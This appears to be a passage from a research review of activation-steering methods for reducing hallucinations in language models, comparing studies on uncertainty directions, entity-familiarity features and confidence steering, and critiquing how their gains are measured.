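Random vectors, used as a control, also reduced confident hallucinations, but by less than the proper direction did. On NQ-Open, confident hallucinations in Llama-3.1-8B fell from 40.2% to 26.2% with the proper direction and to 35.2% with random vectors of the same strength. On TriviaQA, they fell from 23.3% to 19.0% with the proper direction and to 20.1% with random vectors, which is about three quarters of the effect. Disturbing the model on the flagged questions is evidently enough to prevent some confident errors.

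Sampling ten answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so Ji and colleagues also tried probes that predict both uncertainties from the question alone. The probes worked less well. On TriviaQA, confident hallucinations fell only to 22.3%. On PopQA they fell from 33.7% to 29.7%, while verbal uncertainty on correct answers rose from 0.17 to 0.39.

The paper does not compare steering with simply putting "I am not certain of this" in front of every answer that the same detector flags. That would hedge the same errors without losing any right answers, so steering would need to produce better-chosen hedges to be worth using.

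### Declining by default

Research on name recognition in language models suggests why they sometimes invent answers when they could decline. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that represent being unable to answer appear to be active by default when the model replies to a user. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates other features that suppress them, and the model answers. Intervening on these features can make the model act as if it knows something it does not, or as if it lacks knowledge it has.

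A model can hallucinate when it recognises a name but doesn't know the fact it was asked for. In one case, Haiku recognised a researcher's name and then gave a wrong answer about which paper that person had written. The same could happen with the Kelsham question. If the model has read about the Kelsham railway, the name may be familiar enough to suppress the default, even though the model never learned the date of the bridge.

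Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features of this kind in Gemma 2. They asked the base model about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that were active on one group and inactive on the other, and kept those that worked best across all four types. One feature responded to "Yellow Submarine" and another to "Turquoise Submarine", a made-up Beatles song.

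Although these features came from the base model, they also affected refusals in the chat version. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the 2-billion-parameter model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and it could also make the model decline a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent an answer to a question it declined without steering, as happened with a question about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

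Part of the effect seems to come from a change in how the model recalls facts. Later attention heads normally draw information about a name from its last token. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced their attention to that token, even for famous names. Steering may therefore make the model less able to find the answer as well as more willing to decline.

### Do models use these features themselves?

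The vectors that Ferrando and colleagues added were about twice as long as the activations, far outside the natural range. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether values of the same features within that range would have any effect. They first reproduced the published steering, which raised abstention on unknown names from 33% to 79%. They then set the unknown-name feature to a value near the top of its natural range, at the name's last token only. This raised abstention by 1.5 percentage points, with an interval that includes zero. A value far beyond the natural range raised it by 12 points.

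In another test, they copied the feature's value from a question about an unknown name into a matching question about a known name. This reproduced only 12% of the normal difference in abstention between the two questions, and the interval again included zero.

The known-name feature did no better. Gemma answers questions about the game *Battlefield Play4Free* more accurately when they use its full name than when they use the abbreviation "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the whole activation from the common name to the rare one raised it by 10.6 points, but copying only the feature's value did not change accuracy.

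The default-to-decline account could still be right, because the model may represent familiarity across many features. Che and Li used a direction defined by the difference in means between known and unknown names. Ordinary values along it reproduced 89% of the normal difference in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 27% in Gemma. Removing the direction from Llama's activations had little effect, so that model can probably reach the same decision in other ways. Near-universal refusal under strong steering is therefore weak evidence about why the unsteered model invents answers.

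A direction that detects unknown names can even make hallucination worse. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 2B questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" A probe perfectly separated invented places and people from real ones, but adding the difference in means between the two groups made the model decline less often and invent more answers. They attribute this to a mechanism that copies the name in the question into the answer and overrides the signal that the name is unknown.

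A direction built from output words worked better. It favours openings like "Unfortunately" over openings like "The", and adding it cut invented answers from about 70% to 40% without causing any refusals on 50 real questions. Galeone and colleagues then rotated this direction by 15 degrees towards one built from words of refusal. On new questions, the model declined 73% of those with obviously invented names and 60% of those with plausible invented names, such as the Treaty of Valmora. It wrongly declined about one of the 55 real questions. Most fixed vectors do worse, but all the questions the model was meant to decline were about things that do not exist. Questions about obscure details of real things, such as a bridge's opening date, are harder.

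Steering or declining based on familiarity has another drawback. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that a system that declines when a name is unfamiliar will decline more often on questions about little-known people and places, including when the model has the right answer.

### Steering towards confidence and counting accuracy

*Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* instead proposes USteer, which tries to make the model more confident at every token, on the theory that confident states more often lead to right answers.

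At each of several late layers, USteer works out which token the model would choose if it stopped there. It then measures how closely the activation points towards that token's output vector:

g = (w·z)² / ‖z‖²

Here z is the activation, rescaled as it would be before the final output, and w is the vector for the chosen token. USteer takes one small step in the direction that raises g fastest, then passes the result to the next layer. The direction changes with every token, so the method doesn't need labelled examples to build it, though the researchers used a validation set to choose the step size.

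| Model | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.9% → 54.1% | 58.5% → 63.3% | 34.2% → 36.2% | 37.8% → 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 77.7% → 79.2% | 68.6% → 70.7% | 79.9% → 81.0% | 54.7% → 55.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 86.5% → 86.9% | 78.6% → 79.0% | 94.5% → 95.0% | 77.2% → 77.2% |

The gains are consistent but small. Qwen3-32B gets about 12 more answers right out of 3,023, and only one more on StrategyQA. The 95% intervals for the smaller models extend about 2 to 6 points either side, which the paper acknowledges is too wide for firm claims of significance. Repeated sampling on CommonsenseQA gives somewhat better evidence, as the 1-billion-parameter model gains 2 to 3 points at each of four temperatures.

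The paper describes these gains as reduced hallucination, but it counts every wrong answer as a hallucination, including arithmetic mistakes and wrong choices from a list. The models could not decline to answer, and the researchers did not score hedges, so each hallucination removed is a right answer gained, which is the correction in the table of 100 answers. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, hallucinations and right answers both fell, so comparing the two percentages would be meaningless. A fair comparison would run both methods on the same questions, allow the model to decline, and report right, wrong, hedged and declined answers separately.

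USteer may also make the remaining errors harder to spot. Its gains were largest where the model was least confident, reaching 14 points for the smallest model on its least confident 5% of answers. The paper warns that steering can reinforce a confident mistake. On CommonsenseQA, the average probability of the sampled tokens rose from 0.77 to 0.80 at the lowest temperature, and repeated runs disagreed less often. If steering also makes wrong answers more consistent, semantic entropy will flag fewer of them, but the paper does not test this.

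### Invented facts and long traces

Steering against doubt is more directly risky when a model lacks the answer. When Lavi and colleagues subtracted their unanswerability direction, their models attempted about four fifths of the unanswerable questions. The Wilson Brown example shows the same problem. Any method that makes a model more willing to answer should therefore also be tested on questions the model ought to decline. The USteer experiments did not include such questions.

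Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, a follow-up on a reasoning model, shows how such harm can be mistaken for success. Vicentino looked for entity features in Qwen3.6-27B. The best one separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.81, but steering with it did not make the model better at choosing which questions to decline. Removing 200 features at once had an effect four to eight standard deviations larger than removing 200 random ones.

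Claude then judged the answers for correctness and found that the model was making things up more often. On questions about known names, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77%, and right answers fell from 8% to zero. The comparison with random features had shown that the effect was real, but not that it was an improvement. The starting accuracy of 8% is very low for names the model supposedly knew, so the damage might be larger or smaller on easier questions.

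No published experiment seems to have steered doubt throughout a long reasoning trace and then counted the invented facts. Ji and colleagues tested sentence-length answers, and the USteer outputs averaged about 35 tokens in the only setting where the paper reports a length. Cheng and colleagues steered long traces towards confidence, but all of their questions were answerable. Two of their three models became more likely to keep both right and wrong answers.

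Hallucinations are also hard to count in long traces. A model may invent a fact partway through its reasoning, as one model did when it added a $9.99 handling charge to a mathematics problem, and then hedge its final answer. A count based only on final answers would show an improvement, even though the invented fact is still in the trace. Steering could also help the model correct itself, if doubt at the right moment made it go back and notice that the problem never mentioned a charge. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to check each factual claim in the trace against the question or a reference, with and without steering, and record whether the model later withdrew any that failed the check.
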